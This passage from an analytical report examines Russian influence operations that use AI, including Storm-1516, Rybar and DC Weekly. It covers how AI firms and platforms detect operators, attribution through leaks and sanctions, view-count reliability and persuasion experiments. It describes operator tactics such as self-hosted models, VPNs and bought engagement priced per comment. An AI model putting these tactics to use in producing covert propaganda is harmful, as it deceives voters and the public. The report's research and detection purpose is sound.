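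Counting links also misses some of the influence. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, one of which left no citations, so its researchers had to read the answers to work out where the content came from. A cited link may also have no effect on users, and none of these studies measured how many people open the sources or believe what they find there.

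## What AI companies and platforms have found, and whom it points to

AI companies could count how often users see propaganda in a chatbot's answers, and they also know who uses the chatbot to write it. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny. Social networks mainly see who logs in and what the accounts post. Neither kind of company usually sees who ordered the operation. Linking accounts to a government takes other evidence, which for Storm-1516 comes from sanctions, the press and two leaks.

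### What a chatbot's maker can see

Prompts often reveal more about who is behind an operation than the posts they produce. The operators who promoted the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank, mostly wanted comments in English but wrote their requests in Russian, which OpenAI could see and readers could not. In the case behind the "Dr Godsin" articles, which OpenAI calls "No Bell", the user pasted in a manager's Russian instructions, with detailed feedback on some of the articles. Readers could not have known from the articles that a manager was involved.

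Some requests leave no public trace. One Burke Institute operator repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of posts from a group of Telegram channels. Someone who had to report on foreign-language channels would need these, but an ordinary subscriber probably wouldn't.

Login data do not reliably show where an operator is. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so operators there connect through VPNs, which make them appear to be in another country. Working hours are harder to disguise. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a group that wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm, prompted in the simplified characters of mainland China and was mostly active during mainland business hours. But working hours are little help in telling Russian operators from those in some nearby countries, because Moscow keeps the same time as Minsk all year and as Chișinău in summer.

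A single request to an AI model rarely proves malicious use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests that an honest user might also make, such as translating a text or building a website. The evidence is therefore strongest when the company finds the output elsewhere online.

OpenAI cannot see activity on other companies' tools or on models that run on an operator's own computer. Euromaidan Press' *The Register* (2025) reports that Recorded Future's researchers found John Mark Dougan's CopyCop network, a supplier of Storm-1516, ran its own models based on Llama 3, which Meta lets anyone download. This is probably the main reason none of the OpenAI cases below concerns Storm-1516.

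### The Rybar accounts

OpenAI named the Rybar case "Fish Food", because the users were feeding text to a network whose name means fisherman. The investigators worked outwards from the ChatGPT accounts:

1. The users prompted mostly in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English and Spanish. At least some of them were probably in Russia.
2. OpenAI searched for the generated text and found it on Rybar's own Telegram channel, in a tweet with Rybar's branding and on a Spanish-language website.
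3. It also found the main user's English comments, word for word, on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to Rybar. Six of seven tweets from one prompt turned up this way.
4. In August 2025 the same user pasted in a REST Media article that accused Germany of building an influence network in Moldova, and asked for comments on it. Three Telegram channels each posted one of them, with a link to the article.

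An exact match of a whole comment is unlikely to be a coincidence. In another batch, four Telegram accounts posted four generated texts, and two of the posts quoted the other two. Readers would have seen accounts reacting to each other, although a single user had requested the whole conversation.

OpenAI could not establish how the matching comments got from ChatGPT to the accounts. The accounts also seem to have posted material that OpenAI's models had not written. They may belong to Rybar, or their owners may take texts from it for money or out of conviction.

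The main user also wanted help selling Rybar's services, and asked for an English translation of a list that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients. The services included running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual "investigative" website about Africa and paid articles in French-language media. In other prompts, the user outlined a campaign to inflame protests in Madagascar and asked about elections in Burundi and Cameroon. The most ambitious project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year, more than a year's wages for all 200 InfoLeaders in Moldova (about $400,000). But OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals, so the figure is best read as an asking price.

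The Moldovan part of the case is convincing because two investigations traced it to Rybar using different evidence. In September 2025, DFRLab tied REST Media to Rybar from clues on the site itself, without seeing any prompts. OpenAI then found a Rybar user promoting REST. Neither investigation traced the operation as far as the Russian government. Rybar's author once worked in the defence ministry's press service, but Rybar pitches election interference to clients, as a business would.

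### Other Russian operators on ChatGPT

OpenAI has published several more cases. The table gives its ratings on the Breakout Scale.

| Case | Made public | Aimed at | Main use of ChatGPT | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad Grammar" | May 2024 | Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states, the United States | Short comments for Telegram | Two at most |
| "Stop News" | October 2024, again in October 2025 | Africa, Britain | Articles, posts and video scripts | Two, lowered from Three |
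| "No Bell" | February 2026 | Sub-Saharan Africa | Long articles and posts | Four, low end |
| "Fish Food" | February 2026 | Several regions | Posts and comments | Three, top end |
| International Burke Institute | August 2026 | Mostly Western countries | Posts promoting the institute | Three, low end |
| "Dark Clark" | October 2026 | Latin America | Reports to a superior | Five |

Only "Bad Grammar" and "Fish Food" clearly concerned any of the small states on Russia's border, and "Fish Food" did so mainly through comments on one article. The best evidence that Russian operators use AI is therefore of little help in judging its use against Moldova, and of even less help for Armenia or Georgia.

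The operators of "Bad Grammar" used ChatGPT to fix the code of a Telegram bot and to write political comments in Russian and English. The name refers to their poor English. A year later, bots did much the same thing in Moldovan comment sections on a far larger scale, but nobody has linked them to the same people.

The operators of **Stop News** seem to work for a Russian marketing company. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how they typically pasted a long Russian text into ChatGPT and asked for a video script, then a French translation, then a description and hashtags. For the most elaborate videos, they cut the Russian script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a prompt for each, apparently to feed into another company's video generator. OpenAI could match the finished pictures to the prompts but could not tell which generator had made them. One caption confused the French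 words *ces* and *ses*, a mistake that ChatGPT's translation did not contain. A program had probably written the caption from the soundtrack, and nobody who knew French had checked it.

The same users wrote advertisements for what looked like ordinary Russian businesses and for unlicensed online gambling, so OpenAI suspects that a company selling influence alongside its normal marketing was behind the work. The influence posts drew little engagement. The main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

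OpenAI investigated AI-generated social media posts and found that they promoted the website of the Burke Institute, which published its own "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. ChatGPT had not written the site's articles, so OpenAI would have had little reason to look at the site without those posts. Once OpenAI had published its findings, outsiders could check the institute's claims. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that UNICEF denied being a partner, although the website still lists it as one. OpenAI places the ChatGPT users in Russia but names no organisation behind them.

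**Dark Clark** is the highest-rated case and the hardest to judge. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes reports the operators wrote to their superior with ChatGPT. They claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools asking them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard as responsible for wartime massacres. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, adds that according to these reports, some schools complied and sent photographs.

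OpenAI did find matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so each claim in their reports has to be checked separately.

According to Antoniuk, OpenAI saw signs of a connection to Politology, an organisation that reportedly grew out of Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, but did not attribute the campaign to it. One sign was that the operators claimed credit for actions that others had linked to Politology, including an invented story about the Argentine president buying Cartier collars for his dogs. This evidence is weaker because people who take credit for other people's work could have done so here too. The operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner, Prigozhin's mercenary company, which could mean that they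 worked for Politology or that they had read about it.

Lautman cites two other investigations that seem to fill the gap. In one, leaked documents show Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, taking over Politology. In the other, the research group All Eyes on Wagner found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions connected to Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. Nobody has shown that those subscriptions were linked to Dark Clark. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably hold billing records that could settle whether they were.

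### What the social networks publish

Before Moldova's 2025 election, Google announced that it had removed over 1,000 YouTube channels for taking part in influence operations aimed at the country. That is about twice as many accounts as in the largest network outside researchers described there, and YouTube hardly appears in their studies. Either the researchers missed a big operation or most of the channels had few viewers. Google published only the number of channels, so nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

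Meta names the operators more often. Before Moldova's vote of October 2024, it removed 51 accounts, pages and groups that addressed Russian speakers, and traced the network mainly to Transnistria. Meta also shares leads, one of which started the "No Bell" case. In that case, OpenAI had the drafts, and Facebook's page information listed Russia and Ukraine among the administrators' locations. One page, "Kenya Watchtower", had previously been called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators bought an existing page.

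TikTok publishes lists of the covert networks it removes, with the number of accounts and followers in each. The lists leave out what the company decided to keep, including most of the 443 channels Moldova asked it to remove. Microsoft publishes research on state-backed groups for its security customers. Its 2024 report on Taiwan is the main example here.

X publishes the least about covert operations, although most of the Storm-1516 posts that can be counted are there. Starting in 2018, when it was still called Twitter, the company released archives of posts it had tied to governments, and researchers could analyse all of them. That practice lapsed after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. X displays view counts and follower numbers, and profiles can now show the country an account is based in. DFRLab and OpenAI both relied on such public data, which does not show whether one person logs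 in to twenty accounts.

### From accounts to the Russian state

The case that Russia's state runs Storm-1516 has four links:

1. The false stories come from one operation.
2. That operation used Dougan's websites.
3. Dougan worked for the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank that Valery Korovin heads and the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin co-founded.
4. Russian military intelligence, the GRU, paid and guided the Center.

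The first link is the easiest to check because it rests on public posts. VIGINUM documented the same accounts repeatedly spreading the same kind of staged scandal. Microsoft gives "Storm" numbers to groups whose backers it has not yet determined, so the name doesn't show who is behind them.

Researchers disagree about the second link. In a September report on CopyCop, Recorded Future (2025) counted over 300 sites from that year and thought it "very likely" that Dougan ran them with support from the Center and the GRU. The Gnida Project, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, agrees that Dougan ran the fake news sites from late 2023 to late 2024 but found no clear evidence that he did so afterwards, though it recognised his voice in the narration of one campaign. The disagreement matters because the campaigns against Moldova's 2025 election and against Armenia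 came after late 2024.

The Washington Post supplied the first public evidence for the other two links. In October 2024 it reported that the GRU had funded Dougan and directed him through Korovin, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT—it's run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025) recounts. The newspaper had seen documents obtained by a European intelligence service. At the end of 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned the Center. According to the Gnida Project's summary, the Treasury said that a GRU unit had given the Center and its helpers money and guidance to build an AI server and a network of 100 websites. The Center could challenge this formal finding in an American court, but the Treasury did not publish the intelligence behind it.

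#### The hack of Dougan's computers

On November 10, 2026, hackers released data from Dougan's machines. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, an article for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, reports that the files confirm the Center's funding. They include messages from Yuri Khoroshenky, whom earlier press reports identified as an officer of the GRU's Unit 29155, which handles sabotage and political interference. In 2022 and 2023, Khoroshenky regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake websites.

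*Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), an article in The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet in exile, adds that Khoroshenky worked under cover as the Center's deputy director. In May 2022 the officer asked Dougan to post two links on Telegram about supposedly sinister American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia, and Dougan immediately did. The GRU was therefore directing content as well as paying bills, at least once.

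Lyndell concludes that Dougan received virtually no money personally. In July 2022 a friend sent Dougan 70,000 rubles, about $840, so that the migration office would see enough money in the bank account. Lyndell's conclusion is consistent with the payment records, because someone can pay for a person's servers without paying them a salary.

According to Bernhard (2026), in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*, the files also contain a simulation of the program Dougan wrote to spread articles in bulk with the help of AI. If the simulation is accurate, it is better evidence of AI use than a chatbot reply left on a web page by mistake, because it shows how the operator's own tool worked.

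CORRECTIV got access to the data through an anonymous person, who said they were incomplete. Its reporters spot-checked the files, compared them with other data where they could, and found someone who confirmed sending Dougan one of the emails. These checks were sensible, but a hacker could still have mixed a few forgeries in with genuine files. CORRECTIV and The Insider also examined the same dataset, so their articles don't independently confirm each other.

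The dates of the payments limit this evidence more than the doubts about it do. The payments began in 2022, well before the first known Storm-1516 stories. They make it very credible that a GRU officer paid for the kind of sites Storm-1516 later used, but they can't show who paid for the sites aimed at Moldova in 2025 or Armenia in 2026.

### The Social Design Agency files

Another leak, which bears more directly on Armenia, consists of files from the Social Design Agency, the sanctioned Russian contractor behind Doppelgänger. It contains 73 files dated from May 2023 to April 2026, including project proposals and screenshots of chats, according to the Bloomberg article *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026). The Armenian fact-checkers at FIP.AM were the first to report on some of the files.

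The Gnida Project believes the screenshots show chats of Sofiya Zakharova, an official in Russia's Presidential Administration. In them, Zakharova sent someone with the code name "Edward Bernays" a report on "successes in Armenia", about a false story that Pashinyan owned a mansion in Marseille, and another on a campaign accusing Zelensky of corruption. The Gnida Project had already attributed both stories to Storm-1516. The reports mention 17 to 19 "counterparties" who spread the stories and credit them with millions of views, which would fit the suspected payments to X accounts. The reports also cover debunks and how far they spread, so whoever wrote them may count exposure as part of the result.

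If the chats are genuine, an official in Putin's administration was at least receiving Storm-1516's results. The GRU's role is less clear. Zakharova and "Bernays" discussed sabotage meant to make headlines. "Bernays" also sent a link to a German article about people who had blocked the exhaust pipes of several hundred cars to make the Greens look guilty, and commented that "they're writing about us". Because press reports have blamed similar stunts on GRU officers, the Gnida Project infers that "Bernays" very probably has a connection to the GRU. This is a reasonable guess, but "Bernays" remains unidentified, and the Gnida Project itself says that the GRU's exact role in Storm-1516 is not entirely clear.

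The leak can also be partly checked against events. "Bernays" sent a plan for embarrassing Norway as host of a United Nations forum on internet governance in June 2025, a meeting that Russia had wanted to host. Its ideas included claiming that the forum would exclude delegates from developing countries and that the town could not house all the visitors. Storm-1516 did attack the forum that month, but with a story that doesn't match the plan, about an invented environmental disaster in a nearby river. Since the leak appeared after these events, even a perfect match would not have ruled out a forgery.

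The sources make a much stronger case that Russia is behind Storm-1516 than they do for any particular Russian office. Zakharova's administration and the GRU may both have been clients, or one may have approved the other's work. The Carnegie Endowment's *In the Kremlin’s AI Propaganda Blitz, the Noise Is the Signal* (2026) describes Russia's AI propaganda as fragmented, chaotic and often illogical, and argues that this makes it easier to imitate genuine public debate. In such a system, it would be normal for more than one office to oversee the same operation.

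#### Plans for chatbots

Baker and Bengani report that some of the files describe a "Project 2026" to build Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks in several languages, to attract search traffic and shape what AI chatbots answer. Because these are working papers, they are firmer evidence of Russian intent to influence chatbots than Dougan's conference speech. However, they concern the Social Design Agency, and VIGINUM traced the Pravda network to a different company. They are also plans, and an agency that depends on contracts has reason to promise its clients a lot.

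*Russia's AI Blueprint Exposes an Authoritarian Playbook* (Siskind, 2026) was published in September 2026 by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. It cites leaked Russian documents to support the claim that Russia, China and Iran share one playbook for corrupting Western elections. The documents can show what Russians planned, but the claim about China and Iran needs evidence from those countries.

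Someone also chose which files to release. After an earlier hack of the agency in 2024, Zakharova drew up questions for its managers that assumed a foreign intelligence service had broken in. If a rival service was behind the new leak too, it may have held back files that did not suit it.

### Claims without documents

Ukrainian intelligence has made the most specific accusations. As Meduza and The Ukrainian Week report, it says that the GRU's Unit 29155, under Oleg Kushnir, paid for Storm-1516's AI tools and servers, and that Khoroshenky coordinated the operation and its contacts with a hacker group called Ember Bear. Ukraine has good sources in Russia but also an obvious interest in blaming the GRU, and it published no documents.

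The claims in such a statement are best checked separately. The Dougan files now support the claim about payments for websites, and the Treasury's reference to an "AI server" supports the one about AI tools. Neither source supports the claim about contacts with Ember Bear. Even the supported claims may have less evidence behind them than they seem to, because the Treasury and Ukrainian intelligence could be working from the same intercepted material. When allied governments repeat a claim, outsiders can't easily tell how many separate sources support it.

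Governments still act on such findings. In December 2025 Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over interference in its election, and the EU sanctioned Dougan. Russia awarded him a state medal the same month.

### Who checks the companies

Takedown reports have the same weakness as leaks, because the publisher chooses what to show. From the 30 operations it has reported, OpenAI has concluded that those placing stories in real news outlets tend to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company knows how many operations it found and did not publish, or whether it writes up the more interesting ones first.

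OpenAI also has its own interests. It published its findings on the Chinese campaign against American data centres while trying to raise hundreds of millions of dollars to build data centres, and CyberScoop pointed out that it "is not a neutral party". But the company did not exaggerate in that case. It rated the activity One and Two and did not claim that foreigners were behind Americans' opposition to the data centres.

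OpenAI may also be biased toward understating AI's effect, because it sells AI. It regularly concludes that AI made little difference, and in October 2026 it wrote that its latest cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, saw a larger role for AI in the Iranian case from the same report, telling NPR that it had helped the operators write text that legitimate outlets accepted. Security firms have the opposite incentive, since alarming findings help them sell protection. OpenAI and Recorded Future, a security firm, have both repeatedly found that operations had little reach, and readers can be fairly confident when they agree on this.

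Outsiders have caught one clear mistake. In 2024 OpenAI put "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because British websites seemed to have entered "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM and independent researchers then showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add their content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Two and explained why. Outsiders could find this mistake because the evidence was on public websites, but a mistake about a user's prompts or location would be much harder for them to find.

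In a dispute over login data in November 2026, Taiwan reported 2,700 Threads accounts and Meta answered that none had posted about the election. The public had to choose whom to believe. Meta could have released the deleted posts to researchers, as Twitter once did with its archives, so that others could count them.

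## How far the content travelled, and whether votes moved

Outsiders who cannot see a platform's data mostly judge an operation by its view counts, which include people who scrolled past a post without reading it.

### Why view counts mislead

Views are cheap to buy. In a test for the NATO centre in Riga in autumn 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts opened 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and paid commercial sellers to promote them (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). For €252 they received about 37,800 likes, 17,600 comments, 16,000 shares and 27,700 views, delivered by some 30,000 fake accounts. Advertisements they ran from fake accounts brought 206,234 views and 200 likes for €130, and another €121 bought 17,442 comments on them. Four weeks later, 43 percent of the engagement bought on X and 84 percent of that bought on Instagram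 remained.

The large view counts of Storm-1516's Armenian campaigns may mean little. In the fifteen campaigns that DFRLab measured in detail, the average post had about 315,000 views but only 370 likes, replies and shares, or 0.12 percent of views. Total views came to about 60 for every eligible voter in Armenia, but most of the posts were in English, and X does not show outsiders where a post's viewers are.

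The advertising test got 200 likes on 206,234 views, or 0.10 percent, which is roughly the same as the Armenian posts' 0.12 percent. The low rate is consistent with purchased views, but also with real people scrolling past posts that X had recommended to them. The usual response to genuine posts from accounts of the same size would be a better comparison, but DFRLab does not give it.

Some of the audience seems to have been real. The story about Pashinyan's wife and a Muslim man drew 27,258 interactions, or 0.39 percent of its views, and the claim that he would replace ministers with LGBTQ activists drew 26,004. These two stories account for 30 percent of the interactions in all fifteen campaigns. People react to gossip about sex, and bought views would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

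The accounts that posted the stories are another reason to treat the totals with caution. DFRLab could not identify a country for more than half of the posts. Some accounts that did show a country were in places such as Ecuador, Uganda and the Philippines, and they posted about Armenian domestic politics within minutes of each other. One account published the same claim in English, Spanish and French within seven minutes. Automated or paid accounts like these also see and share one another's posts, which adds to the totals.

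Engagement is a better measure than views, but it is still unreliable because it can be bought. At 0.7 cents each, the price of comments in the NATO centre's test, all the interactions in the fifteen Armenian campaigns would have cost about €1,200. It is a little odd that the operators didn't buy more. Perhaps their clients don't ask for engagement, since the leaked reports on Storm-1516 that reached an official in Russia's Presidential Administration credited the stories with millions of views.

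### Seven tweets from one prompt

If AI-written text helped posts spread, posts from the same model and prompt should do about equally well. The Rybar case came close to testing this, because six X accounts each posted one of seven tweets that ChatGPT had written from a single prompt. The most-seen tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-seen had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

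OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than whether AI had written the text. The follower and view counts support this. One account had more than 700 times as many followers as the other, and its tweet had more than 2,600 times as many views. The model supplied six different wordings, which made the accounts look independent, but they had their followers before anyone prompted the model.

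Still, this is one batch of six posts and was not designed as an experiment. It shows that AI text does not bring an audience by itself. Its main gap is that it contains no human-written tweets, so it is unclear whether those would have drawn more or fewer views on the same accounts. The tweets also differed in wording and perhaps in timing, and an account with 600,000 followers may differ from a small one in other ways. Some of the views or followers could be fake. A proper test would have each account post a random mix of human and AI tweets over several weeks.

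Other cases fit this pattern. In the "No Bell" operation, one Facebook page had some 3,000 followers and three newer ones had almost none. The operation did better when African news sites that already had readers ran its articles. OpenAI saw something similar in a romance scam, where targeted advertisements seem to have brought in the victims.

### What election results can show

The governments that Russia attacked hardest, in Moldova and Armenia, both won their elections. Marinier and Châtelet suggest that the operations in Armenia failed, but their TikTok and YouTube evidence shows what a logged-out user in Paris would have seen over one month, not how Armenian voters reacted.

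No one knows what the result would have been without the campaigns. Civil Contract finished 26 points ahead of Strong Armenia, so it could have lost five points, or about 74,000 votes, because of the campaigns and still won easily. The campaigns may instead have had no effect, or have helped Pashinyan by annoying voters, which would fit with his party doing better than surveys had suggested.

The same problem makes it hard to show that the operations worked. PAS won by less in 2025 than in 2021, but governing parties often lose votes after four years in office.

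In a close vote, even a small effect could matter. The best example is Moldova's October 2024 referendum on EU membership, for which the Central Electoral Commission's *Raport cu privire la rezultatele referendumului republican constituțional din 20 octombrie 2024* (2024) gives the official count. The second row of the table is the total minus the first.

| Where people voted | Yes | No | Share for yes |
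|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary polling stations in Moldova | 564,067 | 673,778 | 45.6% |
| Abroad, and at special stations for residents of Transnistria | 185,652 | 65,377 | 74.0% |
| Total | 749,719 | 739,155 | 50.35% |

The margin was 10,564 votes. Each voter who switched from yes to no would have narrowed it by two, so 5,283 switches, or 0.35 percent of the valid votes, would have reversed the result. If yes voters had stayed at home instead, it would have taken 10,565 of them, or 1.4 percent of all yes voters.

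This calculation shows how few more votes Russia needed, but not how many it had already changed. If a tenth of the 130,000 voters targeted by the bribery scheme had meant to vote yes but voted no for the money, yes would have won by 36,564 votes without the scheme. The scheme would have changed 13,000 votes and still been considered a failure, because yes won.

Even a proven shift in votes would be hard to attribute to online content, because payments reached voters at the same time as the posts, and the payments needed no AI. Shor's organisation reportedly sent Moldovans $39 million before the 2024 votes. That is nearly 200 times the €185,000 or so that the referendum's registered supporters spent on their campaign, according to OSCE/ODIHR, the OSCE's election-monitoring office. Registered opponents spent about €66,000.

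The point about readers abroad needs qualifying for Moldova, because more than one voter in seven voted outside the country. A view in Italy or Germany may well be a Moldovan voter's. Without the votes cast abroad (the table's second row), the referendum would have failed by almost 110,000 votes. English-language posts on X are unlikely to reach many of those voters, but Romanian videos on TikTok could. Armenia is different because most Armenians abroad have to fly home to vote.

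### Studies that link exposure to votes

To find out whether content moved votes, researchers need to know what particular people saw and how they voted. The studies of Moldova, Armenia, Georgia, the Baltic states and Taiwan described so far counted posts, views, citations or accounts, and none followed individual voters.

The best-known study of whether a foreign influence campaign moved votes concerns the United States in 2016, before generative AI. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, studied the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose fake accounts posed as ordinary Americans. *Exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 presidential race* (2023) describes the method. The polling company YouGov questioned a panel that roughly matched the American voting-age public in April 2016,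 in October and again after the election. The respondents agreed to share their Twitter accounts, so the researchers could compare each person's exposure to the Russian tweets with changes in their answers.

Trinity College Dublin's *Voting behaviour and exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns during 2016 US election* (2023) found no measurable change in attitudes, polarisation or voting. The Russian tweets mainly reached a small group of users, most of them highly partisan Republicans who had largely made up their minds, so there were few votes to change. The finding covers one operation on one platform and relies on self-reported votes. The researchers' summary acknowledges that the campaign may have had other consequences.

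A study like this can rule out large effects, but it would miss one the size of the Moldovan margin. To compare voters who saw a campaign with voters who didn't, researchers need about 2 × p(1 − p) × (2.8/d)² people in each group, where p is the share voting yes and d is the difference in that share between the groups. This assumes the usual standards of a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With p at one half and d at 0.35 percentage points, each group needs 320,000 people.

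If the campaign reached only a tenth of the voters, those voters would have to shift by 3.5 points to produce the same result, and 3,200 people in each group would be enough. Surveying the same people repeatedly, as Eady and colleagues did, reduces the number further. Such a study is possible in a small country, but researchers would have to recruit the panel months before the election and persuade its members to share what they see on TikTok or Telegram.

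Research on ordinary campaigning gives a rough idea of what effects to expect. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reviews several American estimates. Seeing 21 more television advertisements for Democrats than for Republicans raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 0.3 points. Seeing about 140 advertisements on Facebook or Instagram, mostly in line with the viewer's own politics, had negligible effects, and campaign contact had no effect on average. A shift of 0.3 points in the Moldovan referendum would have been about 4,500 votes, slightly fewer than were needed to reverse the result. The comparison is loose, because American presidential voters may be harder to sway than Moldovans deciding on a constitutional change.

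In the paper's own five-month experiment, people who watched about 60 videos from five progressive creators shifted their party preferences by more than most campaign methods that researchers have studied. In one of the two groups, only a fifth of the videos were political. This seems closer to the Taiwanese personas that posted about food for months, or to Moldovan InfoLeaders with local jokes, than to a Storm-1516 story posted once by a stranger's account. But the creators were real people whom viewers could come to like, and nobody has shown that a generated persona earns the same trust. Videos can also have the opposite effect. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), an experiment with pro-China videos on TikTok, found that Chinese state media made viewers like China less.

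### Effects other than votes

An operation may leave people doubting a result even if it changes no votes. Moldova's 2024 referendum on EU membership was unusually easy to doubt. DW's *Moldova narrowly votes 'yes' to EU membership* (2024) reports that early counts showed a majority for no until ballots from abroad came in. That is normal where votes from abroad arrive late, but it looks suspicious to people who expected the early result to hold. The Party of Communists alleged falsification, according to IPN's *Constitutional Court confirms results of October 20 referendum*, and later called Sandu the "president of the diaspora". Sandu said that the yes side had "won fairly in an unfair fight", so both camps told their supporters that the other side had cheated.

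The referendum result was also legally disputed. Under Moldova's Electoral Code, a referendum passes if a majority of those who took part support it. Of the 1,531,392 people who took part, 42,518 cast invalid ballots, four times the winning margin, so the yes side had the support of only 49 percent of participants. The Constitutional Court counted only valid votes and confirmed the result, but two judges dissented because, on their reading, neither side had a majority. OSCE/ODIHR also criticised the courts for rejecting complaints without examining them. This dispute was real, so Russian operators cannot be blamed for all of the distrust. How much they added is unknown, and finding out would require surveys before and after a campaign.

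Doubts among allies are even harder to measure. The fake Euronews report about a shooting in Latvia drew most of its known views in German, but there is no sign that it reduced German support for the brigade in Lithuania. Such doubts might matter only in a crisis, when a government has to decide quickly whether to send help.

The effort spent on responding is easier to see. Besides the official denials, at least five newsrooms or fact-checking sites in different countries spent time on that one video, which someone could have made in an afternoon. Election officials in small states have little time to spare for this work. According to OSCE/ODIHR, Moldova's election commission had no capacity of its own in 2024 to check who was paying for online campaign advertisements.

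## Experiments on whether AI-written propaganda persuades

Experiments control who reads what, so researchers can measure changes of opinion. View counts are only indirect evidence of such changes. The first experiment to compare AI text with real covert propaganda took place in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) chose six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian. For each article, they gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, one or two sentences containing the main point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate. GPT-3 wrote three articles per subject, and the researchers rejected texts only for their length.

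They then asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with claims from the articles, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Each person read articles on two of the six subjects and, for comparison, answered questions on the other four without reading anything.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
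| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, after a fluent English speaker improved the instructions | 46.4% |
| The same, counting only the best of three articles on each subject | 52.7% |

The last row overstates how persuasive the model's articles would be in practice. The researchers chose the best articles using the survey results, which a propagandist would not have, and some of those articles probably did well by luck. The two rows above the last are a better guide to what a propagandist could achieve with a little editing.

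A rise of about 20 points is enormous for political persuasion, and the choice of topics probably explains much of it. Few Americans would have had a view on whether Saudi Arabia was paying for the wall, so many readers may simply have accepted a new fact. The result is therefore better evidence about Storm-1516's invented stories than about election campaigns. A German who has never heard of the exercise Baltic Trust 26 has little reason to doubt a report about it, while a Moldovan who has watched Sandu govern for years can compare a story about her with what they already know.

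### DC Weekly before and after AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a real propaganda site that switched to AI on a date they could identify. The site belonged to a Russian network and posed as an American news outlet. It helped spread the false story that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, which members of the US Congress repeated. Like EU Files in Moldova, it mixed a few invented stories into a constant supply of ordinary news.

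The researchers downloaded nearly everything on the site before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November. Until September 20, the site copied other outlets word for word, mainly RT and The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched a story that another outlet had published the same day. One of the first new articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

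Because the date is known, researchers can compare the site with itself. They looked at volume, range and persuasiveness.

DC Weekly's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the switch. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers compared the new period with the busier months before that to avoid exaggerating the increase. A statistical test also found a jump at the switch date. The increase is a little surprising, because copying an article takes less work than rewriting it. According to notes that the model left in the text by mistake, the operators also had AI score incoming stories for importance, so they may have saved time choosing stories.

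The operators also drew on a wider range of sources. They had depended on a few sites that already had the slant they wanted. With AI, they could take stories from Fox News or translate them from Russian state media, and have the model add the slant. One leftover note described an article as favouring Trump and the Republicans. The researchers classified the texts automatically and found much more about guns and crime in October than in June, even after allowing for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

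Another of Wack and colleagues' measures is less convincing. They estimated what share *p* of each article belonged to each of 28 topics and calculated the article's entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is 0 for a single-topic article and higher for articles that mix more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which they describe as almost double, though the increase is about 55 percent. The measure also reflects how mixed each article is, not how many topics the site covers, so a site with one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would score 0.

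To test persuasiveness, the researchers randomly drew ten articles from each period, all about the war in Ukraine so that the change of topics could not affect the result. They showed 880 American adults articles from one period or the other, and asked how far they agreed with the author's main point and how credible the site seemed. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The copied articles did slightly better than the AI versions, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases.

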